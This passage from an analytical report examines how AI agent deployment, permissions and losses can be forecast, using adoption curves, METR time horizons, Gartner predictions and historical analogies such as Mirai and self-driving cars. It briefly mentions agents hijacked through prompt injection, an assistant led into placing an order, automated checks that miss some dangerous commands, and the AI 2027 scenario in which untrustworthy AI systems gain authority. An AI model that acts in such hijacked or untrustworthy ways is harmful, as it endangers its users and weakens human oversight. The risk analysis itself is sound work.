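The method doesn't estimate several of the hardest quantities. Xu and colleagues use public incidents to set the size of losses because insurers' claims data weren't available. They leave common shocks to be covered by policy limits, reinsurance or government support. They also exclude general-purpose agents, because an insurer can't compare the histories of agents that might do anything. Stein estimates that half of MCP tool downloads are for general-purpose tools, so the method may not apply to many of the agents with the broadest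 permissions. The method also produces a price per job, so calculating a yearly total requires knowing how many jobs agents will do.

### Unknown and unstable inputs

The main objection to all these models is that nobody knows what numbers to put in them. In the first worked example, suppose the number of agents could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the success rate and the average loss by a factor of 10 each, and hostile encounters by a factor of 30. If every error went the same way, the expected loss of $5 million could be as low as about $560 or as high as $45 billion.

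The inputs to these models also change while people are measuring them, and a table of last year's losses would describe agents that few people still use. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these inputs the central unsolved problem, since attackers work to make past frequencies a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues make a similar point about the technology, noting that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

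The inputs also do not change independently. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an attack on an AI model becomes more rewarding as more agents use the model, while the cost of developing the attack may stay the same. Growth in deployment could therefore attract more attackers. If hostile encounters per agent also doubled in the growth example, the expected loss would be $45 million instead of $22.5 million.

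A model can still show which input is most important to measure. The inputs are multiplied together, so a 10% error in any of them changes the result by 10%, and the input with the widest range adds the most uncertainty. With the ranges above, and assuming independent errors, hostile encounters account for about half of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale) and the number of agents for about 5%. Better records of attempted attacks would then help far more than a more exact count of agents. The ranges are also guesses, but people can usually agree on a plausible range more easily than on a single number.

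That reply works for choosing what to measure and for comparing growth rates, but it doesn't justify quoting $22.5 million as a forecast. It is also weaker if the formula leaves out something important. A company can't tell from an expected loss whether it would survive a bad year. In the common-shock example, the expected loss was $5 million, but the actual loss was either nothing or $500 million. A company in that position needs to know the chance of a loss it couldn't afford.

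### Does only prevention work against irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that their central result doesn't depend on exact inputs. They prove that no amount of review or repair can make some irreversible risks acceptable, and that the only remedy is to make the harmful action impossible, for example by removing an agent's ability to send money.

The proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, because only prevention can then affect the worst losses. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this as a limitation. If review blocks a share of the harmful actions, it reduces the loss by that share and can partly replace prevention.

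In the paper's own example, review would have to block about 98.3% of irreversible transfers to meet the company's loss limit, even if there were no other losses. These transfers, typically of $80,000, happen in about 0.6% of sessions under the worst conditions considered. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is about $148,000, and the company's limit for that average is $2,500. Because the transfers happen in fewer than 1% of sessions, blocking a given share of them cuts the average by the same share.

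That standard is well above the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked. But the $2,500 limit is invented, and a check that blocked 89% of the transfers would be enough to meet a limit of $20,000. If the agent and its reviewer used the same AI model, a fault that affected the agent could also disable the reviewer when the company most needed it.

Prevention must also remove at least 98.3% of the transfers. Attackers may get around it, as Zenity's researchers did when they had Amazon's assistant place an order that Atlas could not.

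Some actions are irreversible only because of how a company built its systems. Once Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours, an alarm raised afterwards could still save the data, so the proof no longer applied to those deletions.

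## Forecasting deployment from trends and adoption curves

Any estimate of next year's losses depends on how many agents people will be running and what they will let those agents do. The simplest forecast extends past growth. Other methods fit a curve that levels off, or start from the tasks that AI models can already complete. A fair test of any method is to forecast the most recent months using only earlier data, then compare the forecast with what happened.

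### Exponential growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period:

y(t) = y₀ × e^(kt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ k. Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises in multiples of ten, so a bend means the growth rate is changing.

Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, according to Stein. This 175-fold increase over 13 months implies an exponential growth rate k of about 0.40 a month and a doubling time of about 1.7 months. If this growth continued for two more years, monthly downloads would reach about 194 billion in February 2028, more than 20 for every person on Earth.

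The same data are a reason to doubt the forecast well before 2028. Stein counted 78 million downloads in total. If monthly downloads had doubled every 1.7 months throughout the 16-month study and ended at 14 million, the total would have been only about 43 million. Downloads in the middle months must therefore have been above this curve, so growth was faster at first and had slowed by the end.

If downloads grew at a constant rate, reaching 14 million in the last month and 78 million in total, they would double every 3.7 months. This curve gives about 1.2 billion downloads for February 2028, less than a hundredth of the other forecast. It also fits the early months badly, since it implies over a million downloads in January 2025. Neither curve describes the whole period. A newer count would show which is closer. For November 2026, for example, the faster curve implies about 500 million downloads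 and the slower one about 75 million.

Growth just after a launch is an especially misleading basis for forecasts. Claude's Chrome extension went from 1,000 trial users to 6 million in about eight months, and at the same rate it would have 36 billion users eight months later. Much of the early growth came from Anthropic opening the trial to more people, which can't continue once everyone has access.

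### Curves that level off

Every product eventually runs out of new users. The logistic curve describes growth that starts out exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling:

y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when the quantity reaches half of K. If browser agents will eventually have 100 million users, K is 100 million and t₀ is the month they reach 50 million users.

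Early data barely help in estimating K, the ceiling. When a product has reached 1% of its ceiling, the logistic curve is only 1% below an exponential curve with the same start, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. For a product with 1 million users, curves with ceilings of 100 million and 1 billion would still be less than 1% apart, and monthly counts usually vary by more than that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to AI capabilities: small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

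Sometimes a forecaster can get the ceiling from another source. For example, a robot maker can't sell more machines next year than its factories can build. But a new permission in software that people already have can reach every user, so the only firm ceiling is the number of users.

The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, explains why adoption speeds up before it slows. It assumes that some people adopt a product on their own and others copy existing users:

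new adopters per month = (p + q × N ÷ m) × (m − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far, and m is the number who ever will. p is the monthly rate at which people adopt without any influence from other users, and q is how much the overall monthly rate rises as adoption spreads. Suppose m is 10 million, p is 1% and q is 30%. At launch, about 1% of the remaining people adopt each month, and once half have adopted, about 16% do. Adoption reaches 15% of m after six months, 57% after a year and 98% after two years, and the number of new adopters per month peaks around month 11.

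As with K, early data barely constrain m. The Bass model also assumes that each person decides once. Download counts don't fit this assumption because they include repeat installations, and changes to default settings don't fit it either. When Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026, many people began working without most approval prompts even though they hadn't chosen to or copied anyone.

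Neither the logistic curve nor the Bass model allows use to fall, which it often does when people try a product and then drop it. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, add this novelty effect:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

N₀ is the number of people who try the agent out of curiosity, and α is how quickly they leave. U is the number who will find it useful in the long run, and β is how quickly they arrive. Suppose 1 million curious people leave at a rate of 0.5 a month, while 3 million lasting users arrive at a rate of 0.05. The number of users falls to about 640,000 in under three months and then climbs towards 3 million. Someone who extrapolated from the first two months would predict that the product would soon fail.

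Alpay and Alpay test the curve mostly on artificial data, and they warn that α and β are hard to tell apart without both early and late measurements. They report a 12-week trial with 850 users, in which β was about twice as high for a tool built deeply into people's existing software as for a standalone one. If this holds for browser agents, an agent inside Chrome should spread faster than one that requires a new browser, as Atlas did.

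### What the tool data show about the ceiling

Stein fitted curves of this kind to the registry data. The share of downloads that were for general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% in the study, and the fitted curve for it is

y = L − e^(a + bt + ct²)

L is the ceiling, and a, b and c determine how the share approaches it. The best estimate of L is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 100%. This interval is wide enough that the share may have already stopped growing or may keep growing until every download is for a general-purpose tool.

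The curve still fits the past months fairly well. Its R² is 0.84, meaning it accounts for 84% of the variation in the monthly shares. But R² only measures fit to past months, and curves with very different ceilings can fit those months about equally well.

A curve that fits the data more closely can give an even worse forecast. Stein fitted another curve, with an R² of 0.97, to the share of new servers with traces of an AI coding agent. That share rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points a month and reached 62% in February 2026. At the same pace it would pass 100% in December 2026, which is impossible.

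The recorded share may level off well below 100% even if AI helps write every server, because some of that help leaves no trace. In a check of 197 repositories, a commercial detector classified the documentation of 85 as AI-written, but Stein's method found signs of an AI agent in only 24 of those. The two methods look for different things, so the gap between their results isn't a true error rate.

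The share of action tools matters more for severity. Stein modelled it as

y(t) = L − (L − y₀)e^(−kt)

where y₀ is the starting share and k is how quickly the share closes the gap to L. The forecasts below use only the first and last observed values, 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026, and differ only in the ceiling they assume:

| Assumed ceiling | Action tools' share of downloads in February 2027 |
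|---|---|
| 70% | 69% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 81% |
| None (straight line) | 95% |

A share above 85% in early 2027 would count against all three curves, and a share below 72% would favour the curve with the lowest ceiling. In either case, one popular new server could have moved the share by several points.

### Forecasting from what AI models can do

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete. To calculate it, METR times human experts on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

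chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (d ÷ H)^b)

Here d is the time a human expert needs, H is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of five hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours.

Most of the following estimates come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
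|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours or more |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found almost the same doubling time for the whole period, but only 131 days for models released since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the recent doubling time at 129 days as of October 2026, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

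Extending that trend from Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 60 hours for the best models in December 2026. This is a projection, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which include too few long ones that the best models fail. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

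Forecasts of the horizon can depend heavily on the starting date of the trend they extend. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's five hours gives about 20 hours by the end of 2026 with the doubling time since 2019, and about 43 hours with the doubling time since 2023. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative.

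That early result was weaker evidence than it seemed, though, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model might have been barely better than Opus 4.5 or 13 times better. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

Growth rates can also change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even a curve that closely fit the earlier scores would have underestimated the later ones.

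Progress on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks and acknowledges that its own test tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

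The horizon also varies by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, including computer use and self-driving, and found roughly exponential growth there too, but different horizons. A forecaster therefore can't use the horizon for software tasks to predict when browser agents or robots will be ready.

### Why capability doesn't set a date for deployment

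*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to give agents control. A formula from Alpay and Alpay helps explain why this caution can be rational. If an agent saves time compared with a person using a chatbot, it is worth using when its success rate is at least

success rate with the chatbot − (saving per task ÷ cost of a failure)

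Suppose people succeed 99% of the time with a chatbot, and an agent would save $20 per task. If a failure costs $200, the agent needs to succeed 89% of the time to break even. If a failure costs $20,000 because the agent can delete customer records, the break-even rate rises to 98.9%. Wider permissions make failures more expensive, which raises the success rate the agent needs.

Time horizons are much shorter at high success rates. According to Metavert, METR judged that models with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more had an 80% horizon of about three to four hours. If METR's curve also holds for shorter tasks, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies a 99% horizon of about four to ten minutes. This is a rough calculation, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

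A model's capability limits how much useful work people can delegate to it, but not how much access they can grant it. A user can already give a weak model a key to the company's entire cloud account. A forecast based only on capability could therefore overestimate useful deployment and underestimate dangerous permissions.

### Early signs in tool registries

Stein proposes using public tools as a leading indicator, because volunteers often publish a tool before a large company offers the same function. The unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared about four months before Anthropic's ready-made one and eight months before OpenAI's. A tool for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version.

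The UK AI Security Institute has worked with the Bank of England on monitoring of this kind. Stein grades payment tools by how much they can do:

- view payment information
- create a payment link or request for someone else to complete
- pay through an outside company such as PayPal
- pay directly, for example by transferring cryptocurrency

A regulator could treat a shift towards direct payments as a warning that agents' mistakes and thefts will become harder to reverse, even if the total number of payment tools stays the same. The AI model's classifications are only moderately reliable, since six human reviewers agreed with them 83% of the time.

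The calendar and Coinbase examples are encouraging, but they are successes chosen after the fact. With 177,000 public tools, almost any new product feature will resemble something a volunteer published earlier. A proper test would take every unofficial tool from one month and count how many had an official equivalent a year later. It would also count the official features that had no earlier public version. If only 2% of unofficial tools gained an official equivalent, a regulator who investigated each one would spend most of the time on false alarms.

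Registries also miss tools that agents write for themselves and never publish. A published tool is weaker evidence of demand than it used to be, now that an AI agent can write in minutes what once took a person hours. General-purpose tools make registries less informative too, because a browser tool can reach a bank's website without anyone publishing a banking tool. Stein suggests also tracking skill files, which may show what people use a browser tool for.

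A developer's announcements, previews and limited trials are better evidence of a coming change in a product's default settings than registries, which don't record such changes in advance. Auto mode, for example, was available as a preview in Claude Code about five months before Anthropic began making it the default.

### Forecasting permissions instead of agent numbers

Two forecasts with the same number of agents can imply very different damage. A more useful forecast estimates how many irreversible actions agents will take without anyone approving them:

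unapproved irreversible actions = agents × share able to act × share auto-approved × actions per agent × share irreversible

Each share has to be measured within the group that remains after the previous step. For instance, the auto-approved share has to be measured among agents that can act. If people with powerful tools are also more likely to turn off approval, an average over all agents will be too low.

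| Input (all values invented) | Now | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 million | 4.5 million |
| Share able to act | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those auto-approved | 20% | 40% |
| Actions per agent per month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those actions irreversible | 1% | 1% |
| Unapproved irreversible actions per month | 1.2 million | 14.4 million |

The number of agents grows by a factor of 4.5, while the number of unapproved irreversible actions grows by a factor of 12. A forecast of only the number of agents would miss more than half of that growth. The count of actions is not a forecast of losses, because emailing a customer and deleting a database each count as one action.

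The share of agents able to act has the most usable time series. Stein provides 16 monthly values for action tools' share of downloads, though these measure the tools people install, not the agents that use them. Several series track the number of agents indirectly, including MCP downloads and business spending on the most advanced AI, which Trout and colleagues report grew by more than 300% in 2025. These series are better for estimating growth than for counting agents, and spending can also rise because each agent does more.

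Evidence on auto-approval is patchier. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had a standing auto-approval rule, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. At that rate, it would have reached 100% in June 2027. The new default in August gave many users less reason to write such rules, so any data series on auto-approval now needs to restart from that month.

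Anthropic reports that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible actions, but a single figure can't show a trend. The 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, including those that only read data, so multiplying it by the share of agents able to act would adjust for read-only agents twice.

The irreversible share has the most room to grow. If 65% of agents can already act, that share can grow by a factor of at most about 1.5. If 25% are auto-approved, that share can at most quadruple. If agents began making payments as routinely as they now edit files, for example, an irreversible share of 0.8% could rise tenfold and still be only 8%.

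A smooth curve is the wrong way to forecast permissions that depend on a few companies' decisions. Suppose 25% of agents have their actions approved automatically, and there is a 30% chance that a large developer will change a default this year and raise the share to 75%. The expected share is 40%, but the actual share will be close to either 25% or 75%. A company planning for the year would learn more from those two cases and their probabilities than from the expected share.

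## Forecasts by analysts and experts, and their record

Curve fitting needs a series of past data, which nobody has for many questions about agents, so analysts and expert panels rely on judgement. Most of their forecasts are about how many agents people will use, and few cover what those agents will be able to do.

### Gartner's forecasts of agent use

Gartner, the research firm that advised companies to block AI browsers, has published many forecasts about agents. In June, Gartner (2025) made three of the forecasts in the table, and in an August press release, Gartner (2025) added the one for the end of 2026. Gartner (2026) predicted how many agents large companies will use. IT-Online's *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (2026) reported a forecast about IT operations, the work of keeping a company's computers running.

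| Forecast | Issued | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of enterprise applications have task-specific agents by the end of 2026 | August 2025 | Under 5% in 2025 |
| Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | June 2025 | None given |
| 33% of enterprise software applications include agentic AI by 2028 | June 2025 | Under 1% in 2024 |
| Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028 | June 2025 | 0% in 2024 |
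| The average Global Fortune 500 company has over 150,000 agents by 2028 | April 2026 | Under 15 in 2025 |
| Half of organisations use agents with minimal human involvement in IT operations by 2030 | October 2026 | Nearly 0% in 2026 |

Gartner's two software forecasts are hard to reconcile. In June 2025 it expected agents in a third of applications by 2028, but in August it expected them in 40% by about 2026. "Agentic AI" and "task-specific agents" may mean different things, but Gartner does not explain the difference in either press release.

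Whether the forecast about work decisions has already come true depends on what counts as a decision. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code's users let the agent make about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out a task. Programmers may have passed the forecast 15% years early if all such choices count, but they are probably far below it if only choices that once needed a manager's approval do.

To go from under 15 agents per company to over 150,000 in three years, the number would have to grow more than 21-fold each year. A few companies that start a new agent for every small job could raise the average that much, even if the typical company had far fewer agents.

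The forecast about cancelled projects could come true along with the others, even though it sounds more pessimistic. If companies start 100 projects one year and 1,000 two years later, and cancel 40% of each group, the number of remaining projects still grows from 60 to 600. The press release cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people at a Gartner webinar, in which 19% reported significant investment in agents and 42% reported conservative investment, but a poll about spending can't show how many projects will fail.

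Newer evidence suggests that many agent projects will fail without anyone cancelling them. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) describes a Gartner survey of 2,002 technology executives, which put the chance of success for an AI use case at one in five. Only 17% had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in use. A neglected agent that keeps running keeps its credentials, so cancelling it would often be safer.

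### Predictions that fall due in 2026

Gartner's 40% forecast is due at the end of December 2026, but there is no public count to check it against. Gartner also worded the forecast loosely, giving the figure as 40% of applications at the start of the press release but "up to 40%" later, which any smaller share would satisfy. Gartner (2025) originally forecast in the same release that agents would drive about 30% of enterprise software revenue by 2035, but revised the release ten days later to call this a best-case projection.

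An application might count towards the forecast as soon as its supplier adds an agent, even if every customer leaves the agent switched off. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. The survey is weak evidence against the forecast because it counted organisations, not applications. Canale and Soulis cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents, but software written with an agent's help doesn't necessarily contain an agent.

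Product labels wouldn't show whether the forecast came true either. Gartner itself warns of "agent washing", in which suppliers rename ordinary chatbots and assistants as agents, and it estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents really had them. Nobody can fairly judge the 40% figure, though the forecast was probably right that many more applications would include agents.

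Gartner (2025) also predicted that legal claims over "death by AI" would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026. Trout and colleagues noted that lawsuits over deaths have increased, but a list of lawsuits would miss claims that companies settled privately. Many claims would also concern chatbots or cars, so even an exact total would be weak evidence about agents' permissions.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *My Top 10 Predictions for Agentic AI in 2026*, published in January 2026, is easier to check in places. It predicted that browser agents would have a hard year and keep struggling with reliability until developers widely adopted common standards. That was half right at best. OpenAI withdrew Atlas, and researchers hijacked agents from five companies, but Google brought auto browse to more people, Claude's extension reached 6 million users, and Anthropic reported large gains against prompt injection.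 The prediction was about reliability, meaning whether agents finish ordinary tasks correctly, which attacks and user numbers don't measure.

The same author expected companies to use agents mostly for internal work and to remain cautious about offering them to customers. The spread of consumer browser agents counts against this forecast, although companies are still cautious about what those agents may do. Google, for example, often makes users complete a payment themselves.

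The author also predicted more CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws) for agent software. This almost certainly came true, and the year's flaws included one in Google's Gemini CLI with the maximum severity score. But an increase was easy to predict for a new and fast-growing kind of software. It also wouldn't prove that agents had become less safe, because researchers find more flaws when they look harder. And the catalogue can miss the problems that matter most for severity. Anthropic filed Zenity's reports as "informative", and a developer that considers broad access a design choice has little reason to record it as a flaw.

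### Gartner's forecasts of breaches

In October, Gartner (2024) predicted that 25% of enterprise breaches would trace back to the abuse of AI agents by 2028. It has kept the figure and the date but changed the explanation. At first it blamed outside attackers and disgruntled employees, who would create agents to do harm. In June, Gartner (2026) blamed weak controls on machine identities, which are the accounts and keys that programs use. By October it blamed unmanaged machine privileges and outdated credential practices, according to IT-Online's *These are Gartner’s top strategic technology trends for 2027* (2026).

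These threats differ because a criminal who builds an agent to attack a company needs no permission from it, while a thief who steals an agent's key uses permissions the company granted. The theft of Drift's credentials fits the 2026 versions much better than the 2024 one. The 25% looks like a judgement, because the 2024 press release gives no method and an estimate calculated from data would probably have changed when its explanation did.

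In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025, and that 15% will have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. The starting figures will make the forecast easier to check. Gartner attributes the rise partly to MCP, whose designers put ease of use ahead of security. It advises companies to avoid any use that lets an agent read sensitive data, take in untrusted content and communicate with outsiders in the same task.

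Trout and colleagues found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, which seems to contradict Gartner's forecast. Both can be right if each application does much more work. The press release doesn't define "minor" or "major", so nobody outside Gartner can check the result until it publishes its definitions.

Gartner (2026) also predicted in March that half of companies' incident response effort would go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications by 2028. Effort depends on both the number of incidents and how long each takes to resolve, so the prediction could come true without an unusual number of attacks.

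Forecasts about cost are rare. According to Gartner's *Predicts 2026*, abuse of task-driven agents will cost four times as much through 2027 as abuse of multi-agent systems. If this refers to total costs, incidents with task-driven agents aren't necessarily more severe. With ten times as many task-driven agents in use, for example, the average cost of abuse per task-driven agent would be 40% of the average per multi-agent system.

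### Trillions of agents

*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 2 to 5 trillion agents by 2036, up from 50 to 100 billion in 2026. Gartner expects just over 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *These are Gartner’s top strategic predictions*). Even the low end of the first forecast's range for 2026 is roughly five times Gartner's figure for 2030.

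The definition explains much of the difference. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues count chatbots, AI programs built into devices, and microservices (the small separate programs that make up a large online service) as agents. Many of these can't act on anyone's behalf. A chip that recognises faces in a doorbell camera might count, although it has no credentials or tools.

Their main formula multiplies the number of connected devices by the number of agents per device:

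agents (in billions) = 25 × 1.05^t × 2 × 50^(t/10)

Here t is the number of years after 2026. Devices grow by 5% a year, from 25 billion to about 41 billion in 2036, and agents per device rise from 2 to 100, which gives about 4.1 trillion agents. The growth in devices multiplies the total by 1.6, while the assumed rise in agents per device multiplies it by 50. If each device had 10 agents in 2036 instead of 100, the total would be about 410 billion.

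The study also uses a logistic curve, which gives about 1.8 trillion, but its ceiling of 5 trillion is another assumption. As the paper describes it, a third curve starts with almost no agents in 2026, which contradicts the paper's starting figure.

The study forecasts demands on networks. A broad definition of "agent" makes some sense for that, because a microservice uses bandwidth whether or not it can act, but it makes little sense for estimating damage. If 1% of the 4.1 trillion could take actions, 41 billion would count as agents for security purposes. Even that number would depend on whether an agent that starts ten helpers for a ten-minute job counts as one agent or eleven, though the job would use the same credentials either way.

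### Robot numbers

Forecasts of industrial robots have a firmer basis, because manufacturers count the machines they ship. In 2017 the International Federation of Robotics expected factories to install about 521,000 robots in 2020 and to have about 3.05 million in operation at the end of that year. Factories installed about 384,000, or 26% fewer than forecast, during the first year of the pandemic, but the number in operation came within about 2% of the forecast. Robots last for many years, and well over half of the expected total was already running when the federation made the forecast.

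In September 2025 the federation forecast 575,000 industrial robot installations for that year and more than 700,000 for 2028. These figures are a poor guide to forecasting agents. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) treats industrial robots as a lasting capacity for physical action, not as fully autonomous agents.

Humanoid robots have no comparable record, and forecasts for them vary much more. In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast that manufacturers would ship about 250,000 in 2030. In 2025, Bank of America forecast about 1 million for 2030. IDC estimates that 18,000 shipped in 2025, so shipments would have to grow about 69% a year to reach the lower forecast and about 123% a year to reach the higher one. Neither forecast shows how many of these robots will work without a remote operator.

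Gibson also reports Gartner's forecast that physical AI will assist 80% of front-line workers at international companies by 2030. "Assist" could cover both a warehouse where a robot brings shelves to workers and one where robots choose what to lift and where to put it, though an attacker could control much more in the second.

### Expert surveys and prediction markets

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, published the first results from a standing panel of AI experts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The panel also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The ride-hailing forecast is closer to a forecast of what AI will be permitted to do, because a driverless car carries passengers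 with nobody ready to take the wheel.

Answers to such surveys can depend heavily on wording. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Both questions were also about what would be possible, and an employer may keep a person in a job that a machine could do.

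In a long-running question on the prediction site Metaculus, people estimate the probability that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. The high threshold makes the answer fairly easy to judge, but an accident like the one at PocketOS would fall far below it. A theft through a hijacked agent might not count either, if the judges decided that the agent had not malfunctioned.

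Forecasters could learn more about severity by answering a set of questions with rising loss thresholds. Suppose they expect two agent incidents next year that each cost over $10 million. If losses have a tail index of 0.7, as some studies of cyber losses suggest, they should expect 0.4 incidents over $100 million and 0.08 over $1 billion. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 33% at $100 million and 8% at $1 billion. Much lower answers would mean that the forecasters expect a lighter tail, which they could check against real losses within a few years.

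### Fifty billion devices and the Mirai attack

The best-known forecast for an earlier technology, internet-connected devices, was much too high. Ericsson's chief executive predicted in 2010 that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020, and Cisco published the same figure in 2011. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21.7 billion in 2020, including phones and computers. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues estimate 24 to 26 billion in 2026. At the 5% annual growth in their formula, the total would reach 50 billion around 2040.

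The shortfall did not prevent a severe attack. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. It tried about 60 common username and password combinations, took over any device that accepted one, and used that device to look for more. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices.

On 21 October 2016, attackers used Mirai to flood the company Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped browsers find websites, so users in parts of the United States and Europe lost access to Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for much of the day. Mirai's three creators had built it largely to attack Minecraft servers, but one of them had published the code three weeks before the Dyn attack, so anybody could use it.

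Gartner had estimated that 6.4 billion connected things, not counting phones and computers, would be in use in 2016. Mirai needed fewer than one in 10,000 of them. The number of devices reachable from the internet with a factory password would have been more useful to forecast than the total. Someone who had correctly predicted far fewer than 50 billion devices might have wrongly concluded that the danger was also less than expected.

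Default settings could play the same role for agents, since many users keep the permissions a product starts with. But developers can update most agents within days, while many of the cameras never received a fix. Attackers also used the devices mostly against other people, and the owners often noticed nothing, whereas a hijacked agent can hurt its own user. An agent can do damage that no camera could, so an attacker might need even fewer agents.

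### Self-driving cars

Companies also forecast that driverless cars would arrive much sooner than they did. Ford said in 2016 that it would mass-produce them for ride services in 2021. In 2018 Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars within about two years, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022, Tesla began a small supervised service in 2025, and Waymo's December 2025 recall covered only 3,067 vehicles. Ford, Waymo and Tesla all had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

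Self-driving cars did eventually work, and Waymo's service was growing quickly by 2025. Forecasters had wrongly treated a good demonstration as a sign that getting approval, manufacturing the cars and fixing the last rare errors would take only a few more years. Small fleets could do serious harm long before the public could use such cars in most cities, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

These examples are a reason to discount forecasts of agent numbers, but people may choose them because they were famous failures. Forecasts can also be too low, as Cotra's was for AI capabilities in 2026. Cars and cameras are physical products, which spread more slowly than software permissions can.

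### Will agents soon get high-stakes permissions?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They treat inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital still has to test it, satisfy regulators, decide who is liable and change how its staff work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise the buildings and the work.

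One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the tool, it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make other hospitals more cautious. Gartner's survey of executives also fits the argument, since only 13% reported significant or transformational value from AI and 4% had plans to redesign jobs for people working alongside agents.

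*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a much faster course. In it, an American company's AI agents take over most of its research during 2027 and build better agents. Pausing looks dangerous because a Chinese rival is close behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, leaders give the AI systems more and more authority despite signs that the systems can't be trusted. The best evidence for this faster course is how quickly models' abilities have grown and how quickly programmers have adopted agents.

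The scenario avoids many of Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles because the first organisation to hand over important work is the AI developer itself. It can give agents access to its own servers in a day, without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this, since OpenAI was running capable agents internally with fewer safeguards than its customers get. But the scenario also depends on governments and factories moving quickly, and the record of self-driving cars is evidence against that.

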